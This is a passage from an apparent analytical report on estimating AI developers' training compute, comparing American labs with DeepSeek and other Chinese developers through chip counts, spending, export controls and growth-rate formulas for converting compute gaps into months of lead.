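The rental price is the main weakness of estimates based on spending. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour under its long contracts of 2025. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, from October 2026, for 110,000 chips that are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. At these prices, Meta gets about three times as much compute per dollar as Google. Rents rose by only roughly 30% in the first months of 2026, so most of the difference must come from the length and circumstances of the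 contracts.

A single company can pay very different prices for compute at the same time. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term commitments (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). It told investors that these commitments cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but not how much more. If the long-term price were $2 per chip per hour and the short-term price were $4, the total would pay for about 1.7 million chips, while an analyst who applied the $2 price to all of it would estimate 2.3 million. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply, so its chip count could soon grow faster than its spending.

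Accounting also differs between companies. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models to their own cloud customers, but before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI thinks that how these chips are counted could change its estimates for the two companies by 10 to 25%.

### From a company's chips to one training run

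Estimating the compute of a training run from a company's chip count requires knowing what share of the chips is used for research and training, what share of that goes to final runs, and how the compute for final runs is divided among models. Analysts often leave out these steps and compare chip totals as if they measured the compute of training runs.

For OpenAI, these steps could lower the estimate by a factor of twenty. Its 1.74 million H100 equivalents, running for a year at 40% of their BF16 speed, would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training. If a tenth of that half went to final runs, as in 2024, all of OpenAI's final runs in a year would total about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, and the largest run would be smaller than that. At fourfold annual growth, a twentyfold difference equals 26 months of apparent lead.

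The error cancels if the analyst skips the same steps for both developers and both developers divide their compute in the same way. There is little evidence on how similarly developers divide their compute, and the best comes from the MiniMax and Z.ai filings. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025.

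Neither company disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it by running the hardware formula in reverse. They divided each released model's training compute by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because companies pay for training some months before they release a model, Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that began one quarter after that year did. For a pretraining run of 10^25 FLOP, their ranges give costs from $12 million to $56 million. To account for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values.

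By this method, final runs cost MiniMax roughly $32 million, a share of 22.6%, and Z.ai $27 million, a share of 12.3%. OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%, or about half a billion dollars. All three shares are well below half, so the finding that final runs take a minority of the spending seems fairly secure. The differences between the companies are much less secure. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, nearly the same as Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could not remove the research spending on Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's true share may be lower than they estimated, because its filing does not give the cost of research on chips the company owns.

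Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its R&D compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report three things, including compute allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven R&D took about 12%. These percentages are useful for judging Anthropic's priorities but not very useful for estimating the size of its training runs, because neither isolates final runs. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because a large run in progress would lower the share of everything else. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from inside the company, which would make it possible to check them.

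Spending figures offer a rough check on Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. If a tenth of the R&D money went to final training runs, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization in BF16, those runs would total about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that total were split among several models, most of them would fall below 10^26 FLOP. The one-tenth figure is the share OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it applies to Anthropic, but a research budget of billions of dollars is still compatible with final runs below 10^26 FLOP.

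### Comparing the American developers

Epoch AI has estimated the total compute that five American developers used for research, training and serving customers. The figures below are in H100 equivalents, and the ranges are 90% intervals.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
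| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20 to 30% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about installation delays. The total was probably below half even with DeepMind and Meta's laboratory included. Much of the rest serves other uses, such as recommending posts and advertisements, so the number of chips in a country or parent company is a poor guide to how many its leading AI developer has.

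Epoch AI's Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. If both trends continued, OpenAI's spending relative to Anthropic's would fall by a quarter each year. Compute grows faster than spending when newer chips do more work per dollar. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled while its cloud bill rose about 2.4-fold.

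Even within 2025, the gap between these two companies depends on the measure. The table shows their ratio on each measure and converts it into time, assuming fourfold annual growth.

| Measure, 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute spending | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 2.4 | 7.6 months |
| R&D compute spending | about $8 billion | $4.1 billion | 2.0 | 5.8 months |
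| Chips at year-end, in H100 equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 | 3.3 months |
| Power at year-end | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.4 | 2.6 months |

Several things could explain why the spending gap is so much wider. Anthropic uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. Its growth may also have come late in the year, which would raise its year-end chip count more than its annual bill. Or OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power may be wrong.

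Ranking developers by these measures can give quite a different order from ranking them by their largest training run, because a company with half the chips can have the larger run if it concentrates them on one model. At the end of 2024, xAI had the lowest median estimate of the five, with about half as many H100 equivalents as OpenAI or DeepMind. Yet its Grok-3, released two months later, is the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. xAI had few customers to serve and had built one very large cluster, Colossus, whose first 100,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilization. Estimates for closed models are so incomplete that a richer rival may have trained a larger model in secret.

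## Why estimates for DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are uncertain

Outsiders can estimate training compute more accurately for several of the best Chinese models than for any recent flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers let anyone download the models and often publish the number of training tokens, so outsiders can use the 6ND formula without guessing its inputs. Outsiders know far less about the chips these developers have. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the clearest example. Two methods give compatible estimates of the compute used to train its V3 model, but estimates of its chip stock differ about tenfold.

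### DeepSeek-V3 worked out twice

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining compute is therefore 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

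DeepSeek also reported how long its chips ran. It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 designed for China to comply with the US export controls of October 2022. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in BF16, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
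| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At their full BF16 speed, the chips would have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the pretraining hours. The 6ND estimate is 35% of that. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, which has twice the peak speed, and utilization relative to that peak was about 17%. Either figure is plausible, and 35% is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining by Chinese developers. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would need 54 days to complete the pretraining hours, which is consistent with the company's report that pretraining took less than two months.

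This checks whether the reported figures are consistent, but it isn't a second measurement, because the analyst solves for utilization instead of observing it. It still limits how wrong the estimate can be. If DeepSeek had trained on three times as many tokens in the hours it reported, its chips would have had to exceed their BF16 peak or reach 52% of their FP8 peak, an extraordinary result on hardware with slow connections. Since anyone can count the parameters in the released model, DeepSeek would have had to understate both the tokens and the hours to hide a much larger run.

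DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3's pretrained base. Epoch AI estimated that this stage took about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, which brings R1's total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature*, in September 2025, that the additional training took 147,000 H800-hours, which implies a smaller total. Even at full BF16 speed, the chips could perform only 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, less than a fifth of the pretraining compute. At 20% utilization, the high end of what Denain and Wu assumed for reinforcement learning, they would perform about 10^23 FLOP, and R1's total would be about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the difference between the two totals is equivalent to about one month of lead.

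### What the $5.6 million covers

The total in the table is the chip-hours of DeepSeek's final training run multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek explicitly left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million. Although DeepSeek never described the total as the cost of building its model, newspapers widely reported it that way, often beside the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend.

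In his *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen objected to the comparison because the figure omits the hundreds of experiments before the final run. He also said it omits post-training, which is not quite right, since DeepSeek's total includes 5,000 GPU hours of it. But V3 learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model, and DeepSeek's table has no entry for training that model.

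Pricing another developer's final run in the same way gives a fairer comparison. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. That is eleven times DeepSeek's total, but Llama took nearly twelve times as many FLOP, so the two companies got almost the same number of operations from each chip-hour. V3 was cheap because DeepSeek needed fewer operations to reach a competitive level, not because it performed them much more cheaply.

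The figure also allows a very rough estimate of DeepSeek's R&D compute spending at the time. Final training runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, it spent between $25 million and $58 million in total. This is probably too low, because DeepSeek also trained other models besides V3 that year.

### What DeepSeek discloses about its later models

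DeepSeek has become less open about hardware since V3. For V3.2, released in late 2025, it said that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining, which gives a lower bound rather than an exact figure. In 2026 it released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the accompanying report, gives the active parameters and training tokens of both, so their training compute can still be estimated with the 6ND method. The table uses developers' published figures to compare both V4 models with V3 and two other open Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

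| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3, released roughly a year and a half earlier. DeepSeek's largest documented pretraining run has therefore grown about twofold a year, well below the fourfold growth used in this report's examples.

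The V4 figures are slightly too low because 6ND leaves out attention, which takes more computation on longer texts. DeepSeek began training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to one million, but it does not report how many tokens it used at each length. The omission is probably small because V4's attention method compresses the earlier text and uses only part of it.

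Post-training is a larger unknown. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten specialists the size of V4-Pro each generate 500 billion tokens and train on half of them. This would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. If each specialist generated ten times as much text and still trained on half of it, post-training would take more compute than pretraining.

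V4-Pro's pretraining compute is just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a small addition could matter legally. The total would exceed the threshold if post-training used slightly more than 3% as much compute as pretraining. If V4's post-training share was above 10%, as V3.2's was, the total is above 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek's account of V4's training doesn't include a table of chip-hours like the one for V3. It also doesn't give the cluster size, the cost or the type of chip that trained the model, so an analyst cannot repeat the check on utilization. DeepSeek tested one technique, which lets chips compute and exchange data at the same time, on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. This doesn't establish that Huawei chips trained V4, because the speedups DeepSeek reports are for running models and for generating text during reinforcement learning, and the code it released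 for the technique is for Nvidia chips.

Some Chinese developers disclose even less. Alibaba announced that its closed model Qwen3-Max had over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not publish the number of active parameters. If a trillion-parameter model used one parameter in eight for each token, pretraining would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At Kimi K2's ratio of about one in thirty, it would take 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

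### How many chips DeepSeek has

The oldest evidence comes from Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Liang said in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer had started with one AI chip and had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. It then spent far more, including roughly $180 million on data centers, and acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before US controls cut off the supply. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, had that many chips at the time. High-Flyer's engineers later described a cluster of about this size in a technical paper, so the number is fairly reliable. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 10,000 A100s are equivalent to about 3,200 H100s.

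DeepSeek has also confirmed that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Together with the A100s, these are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s. This is a lower bound, because DeepSeek's statements don't suggest that the V3 cluster was its whole supply of newer chips.

The best-known higher estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. In January 2025 it estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. It relied on its own industry research, and outsiders cannot check the count. SemiAnalysis also believed that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which may have used some of them for stock trading.

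People often repeat this estimate as 50,000 H100s, which overstates the compute by roughly a factor of two. SemiAnalysis thought about 10,000 of the chips were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with H20s making up much of the rest. An H20 performs about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. If the remaining 30,000 chips were all H20s, the whole stock would have the compute of about 24,500 H100s.

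| Claim about DeepSeek's chips | H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 2,048 | DeepSeek's V3 report |
| 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s | about 5,200 | Statements by High-Flyer and DeepSeek |
| 50,000 Hopper chips, including 30,000 H20s | about 24,500 | SemiAnalysis's industry research |
| 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | A common misreading of SemiAnalysis |

DeepSeek's training runs are little help in working out which chip count is right. At the same speed per chip as V3's pretraining, V4-Pro would need about 7.9 million H800-hours. That would take 160 days on the V3 cluster, 33 days on 10,000 H800s, and about a week on 50,000. DeepSeek could have trained the model with any of these numbers of chips, although the smallest would have left little computing time for experiments.

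Analysts also cannot fully trust what interested parties say about Chinese chip supplies. If DeepSeek had obtained chips in breach of US controls, it would have a strong reason to hide them. American supporters of the controls like to quote Liang's statement that chip bans, not money, were the company's main problem. Nvidia wants to sell to China, so it has a reason to present Chinese competition as strong. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is very close behind. Blablová and Rahman respond in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware has been improving on many measures but still faces major bottlenecks.

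### Four sources of chips

**Legal purchases** are in principle the easiest to count, but export rules keep changing and orders don't always turn into deliveries. While H20 exports were still legal, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million of the chips, worth over $16 billion. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. An analyst who counted the whole order in the spring could have credited Chinese companies with hundreds of thousands of chips they did not yet have.

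The type of chip matters as much as the number. The Institute for Progress describes the H20 order as over six times the size of xAI's Colossus, which is correct by number of chips. But 1.3 million H20s have about the same total arithmetic speed as 195,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. H20s are more useful for running models than for training them because they have fast memory but low arithmetic speed.

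US export rules announced in January 2026 could change the supply much more. TIME cites a CNAS estimate that they could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of AI chips that Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so these chips would add more than four times as much training speed as the H20 order. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of three million H200s in 2026, which would exceed what China could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Both numbers describe what the rules might permit, not how many chips arrived.

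**Smuggling** produces the widest range of estimates. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Prosecutions reveal some shipments, but nobody knows what share of the total those are.

Trade data can show where chips might have been diverted, and Epoch AI has looked at data on Malaysia for this purpose. An analyst compares the servers a country imports with the number its data centers could be using. Any surplus may have gone on to China. In an invented example, a country imports $10 billion worth of servers, and its new data centers can hold $6 billion worth. At $40,000 per chip, the $4 billion surplus is equivalent to 100,000 chips. But if a quarter of the imports were ordinary servers without AI chips, the surplus would fall to $1.5 billion, or about 37,500 chips. Some of those might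 still be in the country, stored in a warehouse until there is enough electricity to run them.

**Rented data centers abroad** let a developer train on restricted chips without importing them. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, though since November 2026 a US rule has required licenses for some of this remote access. A count by location assigns such chips to Malaysia, for instance, and a count by ownership assigns them to the cloud company, so both leave them out of the Chinese developer's total.

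Renting chips can greatly increase the compute available to train a single model. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 GB200s abroad for 120 days and trains at 35% of their BF16 speed. The run would use about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twenty times V4-Pro's pretraining compute. An estimate based on the chips the developer owns would miss the run completely, though anyone could calculate its compute from the model's parameter and training token counts if the developer published them.

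**Domestic chips** are less useful for training than their advertised speed suggests. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a nominal BF16 speed about 80% of an H100's, so a conversion based on speed alone counts 100,000 of them as 80,000 H100 equivalents. Large training runs also depend on memory, connections between chips, reliability and mature software. If weaknesses in these areas cut the Ascend's utilization to half of what an H100 achieves, the same chips would do the work of 40,000 H100s. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and used Nvidia chips instead.

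Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes also vary. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100s at about 2.5 H100s to a B300. That is between 0.9% and 2.3% of the estimate for American production, which is about 6.89 million B300 equivalents. CFR is more pessimistic and argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That implies a starting point under 0.5% of Nvidia's 2027 output. The two comparisons use different years, which may account for much of the difference.

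Domestic chips are probably a minor part of the uncertainty about DeepSeek so far. Blablová and Rahman find that DeepSeek, like Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, still relies mainly on Nvidia. But Huawei's Ascend chips could affect training indirectly. A developer that moves its customers' queries to Ascend chips frees its Nvidia chips for research, so its training capacity grows even though it has no more Nvidia chips than before.

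### From countries to developers

National totals are more reliable than company totals because analysts can start from worldwide sales without knowing which company received each chip. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of AI chips are in the United States and about 10% are in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar American share, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. Both estimates count hardware by location, so neither counts the hardware that Chinese developers rent abroad as Chinese.

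In December 2026 the Institute for Progress projected a compute gap of about 10 to 1 between the five largest American developers and the five largest Chinese ones, and near 8 to 1 between the two countries as a whole. If both projections are right, the top five developers hold a share of national compute about a quarter larger in the United States than in China. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold gap is a lead of about 20 months and an eightfold gap is a lead of 18, so the choice of ratio changes the estimated lead by only about two months.

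These ratios are much smaller than the difference in manufacturing. If Huawei makes only 1 or 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States, while China has an eighth as much compute, most of China's compute must come from sources other than Huawei. Past purchases of Nvidia chips are the obvious explanation. Other Chinese chipmakers and smuggling add to the total, as does compute rented abroad if the count includes it. A forecast of Chinese compute therefore depends heavily on what the United States allows Nvidia to sell and how well it enforces the rules, and less on Huawei's production than headlines about Chinese chips suggest.

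A gap between two groups of five companies is also a poor measure of the gap between any two of them. Suppose the American five have 100 units of compute and the Chinese five have 10. The largest American developer might have 30 units, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's biggest buyers of AI chips, has 5 and a smaller Chinese developer has half a unit. The American developer then has 6 times as much compute as ByteDance and 60 times as much as the smaller developer. If compute grows fourfold a year, these gaps equal leads of 16 and 35 months. ByteDance also uses many of its chips for recommendations, advertising and cloud customers.

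Uncertainty about smuggling also matters much more for a company than for a country. If China holds a tenth of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, it has about 2 million. Missing 140,000 smuggled H100s would make the estimate for China about 7% too low, but that number is nearly six times DeepSeek's whole stock as SemiAnalysis described it. If DeepSeek had received a fifth of the smuggled chips, its stock would be more than twice the estimate.

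### A range for DeepSeek

The errors in these steps multiply in an estimate of DeepSeek's R&D compute for a year. The table uses low and high values for each step. The values for growth and for the share devoted to research are assumptions, since DeepSeek publishes neither.

| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in early 2025, in H100 equivalents | 5,000 | 50,000 | Company statements; the highest common reading of SemiAnalysis |
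| Multiplier for chips added or rented since | 1 | 4 | Assumption |
| Share used for research and training | 50% | 90% | Assumption |
| Utilization, against BF16 peak | 15% | 35% | Denain and Wu's range for pretraining |
| R&D compute in a year | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP | Product of the steps |

The high result is nearly 170 times the low one. At fourfold annual growth, that difference equals about 44 months of growth, which is more than most estimates of the American lead. The number of chips contributes the most to the difference, a factor of ten, followed by the unknown additions since early 2025, a factor of four.

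Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together exaggerates the uncertainty, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If each pair of values is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the combined 90% interval runs from about 4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of eighteen. Assuming independence probably makes the interval too narrow, since someone who underestimates DeepSeek's early holdings because the company hides its suppliers may well underestimate its later purchases for the same reason.

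V4 provides a separate check on the low end. Pretraining the Pro and Flash versions took about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP together. If the lowest estimate of DeepSeek's R&D compute for a year were right, this would have left none for experiments. If pretraining these two models took between 9.6% and 22.6% of a year's R&D compute, the shares that OpenAI and MiniMax devoted to final runs, DeepSeek's total would be between 5 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is toward the lower end of the combined interval. This range could be too low if DeepSeek trained other large models or used a lot of compute for V4's post-training.

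OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP of R&D in a year at 40% utilization, assuming half of them went to research and training. Dividing this by the combined interval for DeepSeek gives a compute gap of between 17 and 300, or a compute-implied lead of between two and four years. Using the same utilization for both companies would narrow the range, but the uncertainty about DeepSeek's chips would remain. V4-Pro's pretraining compute is about 10^25 FLOP whichever chip count is right, so if DeepSeek's final training runs were compared with an American rival's, most of the uncertainty would be about the American company's compute.

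## Converting a compute gap into months

To convert a compute gap into months, an analyst needs to know how fast training compute grows, which is hard to estimate. Credible figures for the largest training runs range from about threefold to fivefold a year. A tenfold gap is a lead of 25 months if compute grows threefold a year and 17 months if it grows fivefold.

### The formula

Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, so that after t years they are g^t times as large. If the leader's run took R times as much compute as the follower's, the trend needs as long to climb from the follower's level to the leader's as it needs to grow by a factor of R. Then g^t = R, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

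t = ln(R) / ln(g)

For a tenfold gap and fourfold yearly growth, t is 2.30 / 1.39, or 1.66 years, about 20 months. Some sources give a doubling time instead of a yearly factor. Fivefold growth a year is the same as doubling every 5.2 months. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so at that rate the lead is 17 months.

| Compute gap | Lead at 3× a year | Lead at 4× a year | Lead at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
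| 2 | 7.6 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 8.2 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 40 months | 34 months |

If the true compute ratio R is twice the estimate, the lead is six months longer than calculated, assuming fourfold annual growth, whether the estimate was 2 or 100. An error in the growth rate g changes every lead by the same percentage. Lowering g from 4 to 3 lengthens leads by 26%, which adds less than two months to a twofold gap and ten months to a hundredfold one. The compute estimates therefore matter much more than the growth rate when two companies are close together.

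The growth rate also has to describe the same kind of compute as the ratio. In 2025, for example, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on cloud services as Anthropic. OpenAI's cloud spending had grown about 2.4-fold since 2024, so it had spent roughly as much in 2024 as Anthropic spent in 2025, a lead of about a year. Converting the same gap at fourfold annual growth, a common figure for training runs, would give a lead of only 7.6 months.

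### Where the growth rate comes from

Most published rates come from Epoch AI, which plots the logarithm of each model's estimated training compute against its release date and fits a line whose slope gives g. The slope depends a good deal on which models the analyst includes and where the line starts, as Epoch AI found when it fitted several groups of models released up to May 2024.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
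|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest to date | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest to date, without AlphaGo | after 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest to date, with AlphaGo | after 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models to date | after mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |

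A model is notable if researchers cite it heavily, it set a record on a recognized benchmark, it has historical importance or many people use it. Many notable models are small, so their trend describes the field as a whole. A model counts among the "ten largest to date" if it was one of the ten largest when it came out, and the trend for these models is better suited to comparing leading developers.

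The start date matters because growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

Two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, also have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated growth rate. These Google DeepMind systems played the board game Go and used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterward, which lowers the recent rate from 4.2 to 3.3.

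The 9.5-fold annual rate for language models is the least suitable for measuring a lead. Early language models were much smaller than the largest AI systems of their day, and their developers were catching up until about 2020. Growth then fell to about fivefold a year. At 9.5-fold growth, a tenfold gap would be a lead of only 12 months.

Epoch AI summed up these results as growth of four to five times a year, and its later figures are similar. Its database shows 4.4-fold growth a year for notable models since 2010. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, shows fivefold growth a year since 2020 for language models among the five largest to date, with a 90% interval of four to six. The number of top models included seems to matter little, since Epoch AI got similar slopes with the top 5, 10 and 15.

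Spending provides a rough check on the fivefold figure. According to the dashboard, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Together these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, although the two trends may not cover the same years.

### Whether the rate still holds

Epoch AI tested its summary figure by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020, to the two largest models of 2023. Both fell between the fourfold and fivefold lines. The last two rows of the table extend the test to mid-2025 and late 2026.

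| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | GPT-3 plus 4× a year | GPT-3 plus 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 1 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^27 |

Grok 4, made by xAI, still fits the old range. GPT-6 Astra falls below it, but its estimate is much rougher. OpenAI said the training run was its largest so far and used more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports. The estimate of about 10^27 FLOP assumes 100,000 GB200s running for 120 days at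 40% utilization in BF16.

On this estimate, the compute used in the largest known runs grew about fiftyfold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra, or 3.1-fold a year. If Astra took twice as much compute as estimated, for instance because OpenAI trained in FP8, the rate was 3.8-fold a year. If the run lasted 60 days, the rate was 2.5-fold. Astra would have needed about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP to keep up with growth of fourfold a year since GPT-4.

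Nearly all of this slowdown came after the middle of 2025. Training compute grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but Astra, fourteen months later, used only about twice as much as Grok 4. Two models are weak evidence of a change in trend, and a rival may have trained a larger model without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate its compute. Epoch AI's fivefold figure is an average since 2020, so a slowdown in the past year or so would barely affect it.

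OpenAI's releases also suggest a delay. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations. OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, a model many people had found disappointing. Epoch AI predicted at the time that GPT-6 would return to larger runs. It did, but a run of about 10^27 FLOP came about a year later than the old pattern implied.

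Growth in the chip supply also suggests a lower rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that it has doubled every seven months since 2024, or 3.3-fold a year.

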